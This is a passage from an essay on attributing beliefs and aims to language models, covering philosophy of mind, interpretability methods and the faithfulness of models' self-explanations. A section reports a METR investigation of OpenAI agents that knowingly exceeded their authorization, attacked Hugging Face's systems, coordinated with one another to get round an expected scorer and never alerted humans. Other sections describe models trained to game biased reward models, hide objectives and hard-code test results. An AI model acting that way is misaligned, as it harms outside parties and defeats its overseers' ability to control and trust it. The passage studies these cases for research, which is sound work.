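The obvious response is to reject the reversed aim as needlessly complicated and prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the chatbot's behaviour is a million bits long. We can also explain the behaviour with a planner and a reward function, and adding a short instruction to run one on the other gives a program that reproduces it. If the pair took only 900,000 bits to describe, that program would be barely longer than 900,000 bits, which contradicts our assumption. So no such explanation can be much shorter than a million bits. A planner that ignores all aims and simply produces this behaviour takes a million bits plus a short instruction, so it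 is about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing both the aim and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs to any explanation. Differences that small can depend on the programming language, so they are not evidence about the agent.

The explanation we would accept is probably longer, because it has to identify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's preferences would need to include the size of such distortions. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and people revise their own. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of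 a reasonable explanation.

What would help is an assumption about the agent that does not come from watching it. They call these *normative assumptions*. A common one in machine learning is that the agent is roughly rational, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If we take the parent's earlier counts for the two ages, 34 and 19 recommendations of binoculars out of 50, and treat every other answer as a telescope, the assumption gives

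value of binoculars − value of telescope = ln(34/16) ≈ 0.75 for the ten-year-old, and ln(19/31) ≈ −0.49 for the fourteen-year-old

Our assumption that the agent is not perverse rules out the reversed aim. It also rules out the possibility that the chatbot repeats a tip without any aim, so that habit would count as a preference under the formula. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the assumption fails when an agent makes systematic mistakes.

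Charity is an assumption of the same sort. People often agree about one another's aims, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that they share assumptions they did not learn by observation. Such assumptions are easy to accept between humans, because we have similar bodies and upbringings. For a language model, the best substitute for that similarity may be the makers' knowledge of training. If training rewarded good advice and the advice improved, the model is far more likely to be good at giving good advice than to be trying to give bad advice and failing. But this doesn't tell us whether the model has an aim, or whether the aim is exactly the one its makers rewarded. In a chess program, we could find the line of code that scores a win. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes searching a trained model's weights for something comparable.

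### Whether the chatbot really has them

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier but note a difficulty with the comparison. Models can use new names to refer to new things, which is easier to explain if they have beliefs, desires and intentions than if they only copy. According to *interpretationism*, the family of views that includes Dennett's, a system has these states if they explain its behaviour well, as they do for people but not for apples. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence, even without being certain of it, should become more confident that language models have beliefs. The argument is sound, but the increase will be small for someone who thinks interpretationism is very unlikely.

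DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour, asking whether it has internal representations and dispositions to act. Representations may not be enough for belief, however. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that models represent the world, but notes that not every representation is a belief. A person can imagine a telescope on the Moon without believing that there is one. A belief is incorrect if the world is not as it represents it, and showing that a model has beliefs takes more than showing that it stores information.

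The philosopher David Chalmers suggests a way to interpret a system in terms of beliefs and desires without settling whether it really has them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had the belief, and he defines *quasi-desires* similarly. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would help most, and quasi-desires to help, we can expect it to offer that solution. Chalmers accepts that models are inconsistent in some areas and may lack quasi-beliefs there, but he thinks they are consistent enough elsewhere to have them.

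Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. That may be so, but a programmer who wants to know whether the model takes the computer to be running Windows or Linux can leave that decision for later. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a bigger problem for Chalmers, because adding "quasi-" does not solve it. The chatbot's behaviour can be interpreted equally well as a quasi-desire for the child to keep up the hobby or as the opposite quasi-desire, badly pursued. Chalmers's full definition requires "an appropriate interpretation scheme", and the word "appropriate" has to rule out the second reading.

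### Weights, conversation or character

When the parent says "it prefers binoculars", the word "it" could mean the trained weights, which are the same in all fifty conversations. The word could also mean a single conversation, which is a separate text that the program feeds back to the model at every turn. Or it could mean the friendly adviser with a steady manner whom the parent seems to be talking to.

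The figure of 34 out of 50 describes the weights together with the hidden instructions and the sampling settings, rather than any single conversation. Once the model has recommended binoculars in a conversation, that advice becomes part of the text it reads, and its later replies tend to build on it. The model's opinion can therefore be more settled within one conversation than across many.

Chalmers considers whether we talk to the model, the hardware, a "virtual instance" spread over several machines, or a "thread" that carries the conversation from one machine to the next. He concludes that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this entity to an Amazon shopping cart. Computers in different places may store and update the cart, but a customer can rely on it and nobody says it isn't real.

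Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that the words "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Some readers thought he was dismissing the systems altogether, so in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he distinguishes a bare language model from a chatbot built around it. The bare model only turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities, and he finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something so passive. The chatbot does things, so it is a little closer to the kind of thing we usually say has beliefs. In his view, the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as the system becomes more sophisticated.

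In 2023 Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. In their example, a chatbot playing Twenty Questions says it has thought of an object, answers yes or no to each question, and finally reveals that the object was a pencil. If we have it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that also fits all the answers. So the chatbot may not have settled on a pencil, even though all its answers were consistent with having done so. We can test an attribution that a single conversation would support by rerunning the model from one point in the conversation, as Macar and colleagues did with chains of thought.

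Another question is whether the character has a mind. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that characters exist only in the user's imagination. One of his reasons is that several models may contribute to the same character in one conversation, so no single thing could have its mind. Keeling and Street argue that the opposing view is plausible. Their title refers to the film *Cast Away*, in which a stranded man called Chuck talks to a volleyball he names Wilson. Unlike Wilson, a chatbot's character answers back, and its answers show fairly stable habits. Chalmers's reasoning also weakens Birch's argument, since an online shopping cart remains the same cart when the computer running it changes. But a cart is only a list, and it is less obvious that a mind could survive a change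 of model.

A commenter on the newsletter pauldfr argues that people talk of personas because they mistakenly look for one set of beliefs and desires that fits a whole model. The commenter would attribute a separate set to each conversation. This approach works well for the parent's chatbot but is harder to apply when hundreds of conversations work together.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

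About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions to a test. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, called for deeper inquiries into the "motives" behind such incidents, and then conducted one itself.

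METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents from the intentional stance throughout, as having beliefs, hopes and scruples. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published text.

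In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave one another messages, and many of them had impossible tasks. METR obtained more than 70,000 of their messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the agents' chains of thought.

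To compare possible motives, METR took 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. It had AI models label every reason that appeared in each transcript, so an agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that would score them, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
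| Gaining shared resources or access | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

These counts alone hardly separate the two leading motives. When the AI models had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that the two motives are often hard to tell apart, because an agent may have wanted the records to learn about the scorer.

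METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand the scorer, and the agents' situation supports this better than the labels do. Many of them were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so a solution would have been of little use. They also had another way to work out the correct flag, but they did not submit it. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. The attack grew out of shared projects to get round the check they expected.

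METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up such a check, and that the agents could have passed by handing in the flag. Their behaviour looks pointless until we attribute to them the false belief that the check existed. Most of it then makes sense, and this is the kind of interpretation Davidson recommended. The same belief fits the warnings agents sometimes gave newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because they thought that having seen it would disqualify them. An agent that only wanted answers would have no reason to give that warning.

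METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. One agent, which had assigned work to hundreds of others, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test. It seemed to lose interest when the other agents found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so METR says it may have stopped for another reason.

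The agents knew the rules they were breaking. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. METR's search found between three and six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

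METR acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the transcripts, and the same model was behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR found that the labelling model often adopted the agent's point of view, and could not rule out that the model had been deceptive. The researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and at least 7 per cent contained some actions that the agents had faked, though METR saw only small, obvious tests of this. The agents' written reasons may also have been rationalisations, like the remarks about survival in the blackmail experiments.

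About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a single internal research model, so the 97 agents interested in the scorer are not independent evidence. They may be closer to repeated samples of one disposition, and the agents were also reading one another's messages. One test would be to run them again with a single change, telling them that nobody would read their transcripts. METR could not run this test because OpenAI had made the research model unavailable after the incident.

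The agents' apparent loyalty to one another is the hardest part to interpret. Some took risks with their own tasks to get information that could only help others, and wrote that they were doing it for their peers. METR describes this as altruism towards peers. But one researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could also explain why they accepted one another's requests. Some may therefore have been acting out of habit, without wanting to help, much as the chatbot may only have been repeating a tip about binoculars. OpenAI's training records might help show which explanation is right, but METR's agreement with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

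## Interpreting the internal computation

Neither the chatbot's fifty answers nor METR's transcripts of OpenAI's agents could show whether a system was pursuing an aim or following a habit. These explanations describe different computations, and a maker can record everything the system computes. *Mechanistic interpretability* research explains a model's behaviour by finding the computations its weights carry out.

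### From activations to features

For each token, a model builds up a long list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. These intermediate values are the model's *activations*. Researchers record them by running the model on a text and saving the list at a chosen layer. Unlike Cammarata, some specialists think that most units mix unrelated ideas. They usually explain this by *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many units. Researchers designed most current tools to work around superposition.

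One of these tools is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that researchers train on a huge number of recorded activations. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them below zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from those strengths. Each feature has a direction d, a list of numbers as long as x, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

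rebuilt x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + a constant

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the following quantity small:

loss = ‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and those of its rebuilt version. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the strength of each feature in use and so favours descriptions with few features. Researchers choose λ, which sets how much a unit of feature strength adds to the total compared with a unit of error. They also choose n, the number of features, which is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise the program could shrink the penalty by using long directions and tiny strengths.

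Suppose, as an invented example, that x is (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and the autoencoder has three directions, which researchers have labelled "telescope" (1, 0), "child" (0, 1) and "children's telescope" (0.6, 0.8).

| Features in use | Rebuilt x | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "telescope" at 3, "child" at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "children's telescope" at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
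| "children's telescope" at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

Training favours the last row because it rewards using one combined feature instead of two general ones, and slightly understating that feature's strength. Some later designs limit the number of active features instead, which avoids the understatement but still favours using few features. Neither preference depends on what the model does with x afterwards. The loss would be the same even if a later layer used the "child" part on its own, for instance to choose simpler words. An autoencoder therefore gives a compact description of the activations, and researchers have to find out separately whether the model computes with the same units.

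### The route from Dallas to Austin

A list of active features is still not an account of how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a relative of the autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features. An autoencoder's features rebuild the activation they came from, whereas a transcoder's features reproduce what parts of the network go on to compute. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the technique on an 18-layer model. It goes as follows:

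1. Run the prompt through a *replacement model*, in which features stand in for the layers that process each token separately. Copy the attention steps, which move information between tokens, from the original model. Add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
2. Read the passages of text on which each feature is active, and give the feature a label.
3. Calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the later ones and the answer. This produces an *attribution graph*, with features as points and influences as arrows. Remove the points and arrows that contribute little.
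4. Group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Return to the original model, suppress or boost a group, and check whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts.

The researchers fixed their labels and groups before carrying out the last step, so they could not adjust them to suit the results.

One prompt that Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Haiku could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features fed "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin", and direct arrows also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then changed the groups of features one at a time.

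| Change inside Haiku | What happened |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakened and "Texas" barely changed |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completed the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

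For the last change, the researchers inserted "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. This is the strongest evidence of the four, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer. For places that were not US states, the researchers sometimes had to amplify the new features more to change the answer. They suggest that such features may fit the model's procedure less naturally.

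Some of the agreement between graph and model is less informative than it looks, because the technique holds the activations before a certain layer at fixed values, so the direct effects there match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answers, which this artefact does not affect. A more general worry is that features might be pushed to strengths they never reach in ordinary use, in which case we may learn little from the model's response about how it normally works.

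Using the same method, the researchers found signs of planning in rhyming verse. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break altered the final word, but changing them elsewhere had no effect. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and cannot tell whether the other half involved no planning or their features missed it. This matters for the binoculars answer because the reader could not tell whether the model settled on its advice before writing the first word or the advice followed from that word.

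Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases that worked, and say that even those graphs captured a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also take the attention steps as given, so a graph of the telescope question might link "ten-year-old" to "binoculars" but could not explain why the model attended to the child's age.

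### What the researcher decides

The five steps require the researcher to make judgments, starting with the choice of unit. Larger autoencoders often divide one feature into several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. "Telescope" might become "telescope as a present" and "telescope in an observatory". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers have no principled basis for preferring one of these divisions. Many specialists treat feature splitting as a technical fault because they assume that a network has one true set of parts, an assumption that Williams and colleagues think needs an argument. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level, and a mechanism at one level can be a component at another. Williams and colleagues propose judging a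 division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose.

Researchers make a second judgement when they label a feature. Williams and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's *vehicle*, the part of the system that does the representing, and its *content*, what it represents. AI researchers use "feature" for both. A direction in Haiku's activations is a vehicle and Texas is a content, so finding the direction does not establish that it represents Texas. One "Texas" feature in the Dallas graph was active mainly on text about the state's law and government. Lindsey and colleagues call it a Texas feature because the connection to Texas was the part of its meaning that mattered to the question about capitals. In another prompt, the legal part might matter more.

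Philosophers disagree about what gives a representation its content. Two candidates are what usually activates it and what it makes the system do. Suppose a feature activates whenever someone mentions a young child and makes the model suggest cheaper things. The feature means "child" if its causes determine its content, and "save money" if its effects do. The two labels would suggest quite different reasons for recommending binoculars. The Dallas experiment avoids most of this difficulty because the causes and effects of the "Texas" group support the same label.

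The researcher also has to decide how much to leave out. Pruning removes weak influences, and grouping by hand hides the differences within a group. Lindsey and colleagues say that many of the remaining features are "boring", such as those that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics. These features are necessary for the answer but do not explain what makes it interesting. The answer to Humphreys's question of which elements of a process are relevant therefore depends here on what someone wants to know.

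Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, warns that complex systems like these are hard to understand but "easy to find stories in". She quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who wrote that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding. A researcher's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is good. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfaction on a quarter of their prompts, but their interventions are much better evidence for their explanations.

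### Forty-five thousand explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests of this kind lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two inner layers of three units each to do the same task as the earlier nine-number network, which is to output 1 when exactly one of two statements is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible explanation.

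To find the part of the network responsible for the task, the researchers listed every smaller network they could make by deleting units and connections. Of these, 85 still did the task perfectly. The researchers then looked for ways to read the units in each of the 85 as logic gates such as AND and OR. They counted a reading only if calculating with the network and then translating into gates gave the same result as translating first and then calculating with the gates. The 85 networks had 45,543 such readings in all, an average of 535.8 each.

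The unit p in the earlier toy example helps to explain how this can happen. Its value is 0, 0.8 or 1.0 when none, one or both of the statements are true. So p means "at least one" if we count values above 0.5 as "on", and "both" if we count only values above 0.9. The values of p don't determine which threshold is right, and if the rest of the network can be read consistently either way, both readings pass.

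Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, replaced the values of some units with their values on another input, made the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and compared the results. This resembles replacing Texas with California. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and both had perfect matches. In total, they found 159 places in the network where one or the other matched perfectly under every swap.

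The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the inner layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. None of the networks had exactly one circuit explanation, and preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the choice to one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the final few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that did those layers' job perfectly.

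One reply is that we do not need a unique explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues raise this comparison and accept that someone with practical goals might be content with any explanation that lets them predict and control the network. Williams and colleagues, who defend using several levels of explanation at once, could argue similarly.

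This reply works for explanations with different purposes or levels of detail, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept both fixed. Their explanations of the same behaviour differ on which gates the network computes or where it computes them. These differences matter if we want to predict what a model will do in new circumstances. Two readings of the chatbot that match on every swap tried so far might lead to different predictions about the next one, just as the reversed aim in the previous section would show only if the chatbot became more competent.

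There is also some reason to hope that large models are less ambiguous. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four tasks. A language model performs an enormous number of tasks with the same weights, but Méloux and colleagues argue, reasonably, that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at that scale has to demonstrate it. They suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must account for every state of the network and justify causally whatever it leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues' error nodes partly meet this standard because they measure how much a graph omits, but nobody can say what the error nodes mean.

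### A hidden objective

Researchers can also check their methods on a model in which they have planted a secret. Lindsay points out that people who know the correct answer may steer towards it and then credit the method. An *auditing game* addresses this by not telling the investigators what the secret is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They gave it documents about a fictional study that described supposed biases of *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to, for example, recipes that contain chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem. They then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about, which suggests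 that it had learned a general strategy of seeking high scores from reward models.

Four teams who did not know any of this then investigated the model, and three of them found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Those three could inspect the weights and search the training data, while the team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its replies. So access mattered, but we can't tell from the game how much of the success was due to reading activations, because anyone who found the documents about biased reward models in the training data would have had a very large hint.

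Lindsey and colleagues, who knew the secret, later traced the same model using 10 million features. In ordinary documents, one feature was active almost exclusively on text about the fictional study. It was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the conversation format. When they suppressed the features related to the biases, the chance that the model would begin a verse about the poem fell from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. In another case, the model listed good law schools and then reminded the user to call the emergency services or to vote. Suppression reduced the share of continuations mentioning the emergency number from 42 per cent to 6 per cent, and the share mentioning voting from 56 per cent to zero.

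In the most instructive case, the model was asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup and answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly. Features for herbs and cooking in general contributed most, and these had apparently become directly connected to chocolate during training. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model had a hardwired habit as well as a general strategy of pleasing the scorer. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so both the habit and the strategy mattered. METR could not determine whether the Hugging Face agents acted from habit or aim. The researchers here could separate the two within a single answer, but they had the advantage of knowing which features to look for.

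### Words the model has not written

Labelling features is laborious, but a newer method called the Jacobian lens partly automates it by using the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

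Take the activation h at some layer. Calculus gives the effect that a tiny change in h would have on the model's final layer, at this token and at every later one. A single text would mix up a general tendency to say a word with whatever that text happens to require. So Gurnee and colleagues average the effects over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives a table of numbers J for each layer. If a certain change raised the score for "bored" by 0.5 in one text, 0.3 in another and 0.1 in a third, its average effect would be 0.3. The lens is then

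word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Multiplying by J carries the activation directly to the final layer. The function norm rescales the result as the model normally would, W, the model's own table for scoring tokens, turns it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher reads the words with the highest probabilities.

When asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply counted to five, but the lens produced "halfway" and "done" along the way, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". The lens produced "reward" and "bias" on a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" on a model disposed to write malicious code. In some safety tests, it produced words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding activations could bring out hidden harmful tendencies. Good behaviour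 in such a test could therefore mislead a reader who saw only the model's output.

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that these activations form a kind of shared workspace, which many parts of the model read from and write to. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. According to Anthropic's summary, when the researchers prevented Claude from using this space, it still conversed normally but lost its more demanding mental abilities. This means that much of a model's processing would not appear in the lens. A model could give fluent advice about binoculars, which thousands of web pages contain, without representing anything about patience or money in this space.

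The lens attaches a word to each direction, which removes one of the researcher's choices but leaves others. An activation can be broken down into these words in many ways, so the researchers look for combinations of a few words, and they call their limit on the number somewhat arbitrary. The lens finds only single tokens, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. An average over 1,000 texts also doesn't show what role a concept plays in this one. If "bored" came up while the chatbot was answering the parent, it could reflect a worry about the child or be a common word in articles about hobbies.

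### Tests in 2026

Four teams and one model are a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained versions of an existing model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, through examples or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. A language model acting as an agent investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

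With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. It had a helper model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. For one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but two of the prompting tools raised it to 15.

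Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce the right clue without the investigating agent, in this case Claude Haiku 4.5, recognising it. One model secretly cheated at programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The result therefore depends partly on the agent, and a more capable one might do better with the same features. Methods that read or altered activations helped most on the models that were easiest to investigate. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with 9 of 12 tools than with chat alone.

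These behaviours were all planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviours that arose by themselves. Its program sampled models' answers to real users' prompts, picked out odd ones, and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 described code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and claimed that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, though the code gives 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but only once in 30 when the program renamed the two inputs a and b, so the original names had caused the mistake.

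Karvonen and colleagues then gave a second AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and a night of automatic tuning by another model did not help.

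They offer a plausible reason for the difference from planted behaviours. Training a model to keep a narrow secret tends to leave traces of it everywhere, so an investigator can look for a concept unrelated to the conversation, as with the bias feature that was active in all 100 conversations. When Gemma misread the code, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools usually detected both the names and the mistake, but rarely the connection between them. One tool's outputs included an explicit statement that one thing caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

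The test did not let the predictor change activations, the kind of step that made the Dallas example convincing, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test also did not include attribution graphs or the Jacobian lens. But it does undermine the practice of reading a few labelled features and taking them for the reason. For behaviour that can be tested by editing the prompt, the parent's method of changing the question and counting the answers remains the better guide.

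### More modest goals

Results like these have led some researchers to set more modest goals. In 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found that a linear probe recognised harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that takes a weighted sum of the activations, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. The team then moved effort away from autoencoders. Later that year, Nanda and his colleagues argued that the field should largely give up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They recommended choosing a specific problem, trying the simplest method first, and measuring success on a task with a checkable result.

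This fits Williams and colleagues' advice to judge a division of the network by its purpose, and it makes Méloux and colleagues' finding of ambiguity less troubling. A company that wants to block harmful requests can count how many its probe catches and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake. The company has little reason to care whether another reading of the network would pass the same test.

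However, a successful probe may explain very little about why the model answered as it did, because it can detect that a request is harmful from activations the model never uses. Someone who wants reasons still has to intervene on the model, but can do so to answer one narrow question. Suppose Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether a child's patience plays any part in a recommendation of binoculars. They could look for features active on text about children losing interest, suppress them, and ask for advice fifty times. If the number of answers recommending binoculars fell from 34 to 15, while suppressing equally strong features about something else made no difference, they would have evidence that the features affect the recommendation. The parent could not get that evidence by rephrasing the question. The researchers would still have to check that the features concern patience and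 not simply young children, perhaps by testing whether they are active on a story about a bored adult.

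## The system's explanations of itself

The historian could not ask the dead optician what he meant, but the parent can ask the chatbot why it recommended binoculars. It might reply that ten-year-olds often lose patience with setting up a telescope. That reply would be good evidence if the system had some way to detect what produced its advice.

A system can explain itself at different points, and *faithfulness*, which is how far a stated explanation matches the process that in fact produced the output, requires something different each time:

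- A *chain of thought* comes before the answer. It is faithful if it includes whatever influenced the answer.
- An *explanation afterwards*, like the remark about patience, is faithful if the reasons or steps it gives are the ones that produced the answer.
- A *report on an internal state*, such as "I was unsure", is faithful if it is true and the model would have reported something else had the state been different.

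The last condition comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). A chatbot may correctly call itself a "transformer-based language model" because its makers trained it to, without examining anything inside itself.

### How Haiku adds

The researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's route from Dallas to Austin also asked it, "What is 36+59?", and told it to answer in one word. It answered 95. Their graph showed two parallel routes. On one, the model estimated that the sum was near 92. On the other, it used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

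They then asked Haiku how it had got the answer, and it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is a correct way to add, and the step with the ones resembles what the model did, but the graph showed a rough estimate instead of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. Training shaped its weights until its sums were correct, but it learned the explanation from people describing how they add, and nothing in training made the explanation match the method.

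The remark about patience may have a similar origin. Any sensible adult might give that reason, and the model has read many sensible adults.

### People who explain themselves

Psychologists found something like this in people long before chatbots. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers knew what had influenced people's behaviour and could compare it with their own accounts. In one, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up at a slide that warned of an electric shock but never at the snakes. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds and knew they were not heartbeats. Yet when asked, they did not report being any less afraid of snakes.

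In another experiment, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions, which shifted those opinions. The students said they had held their new opinions a week earlier, although their earlier answers showed otherwise.

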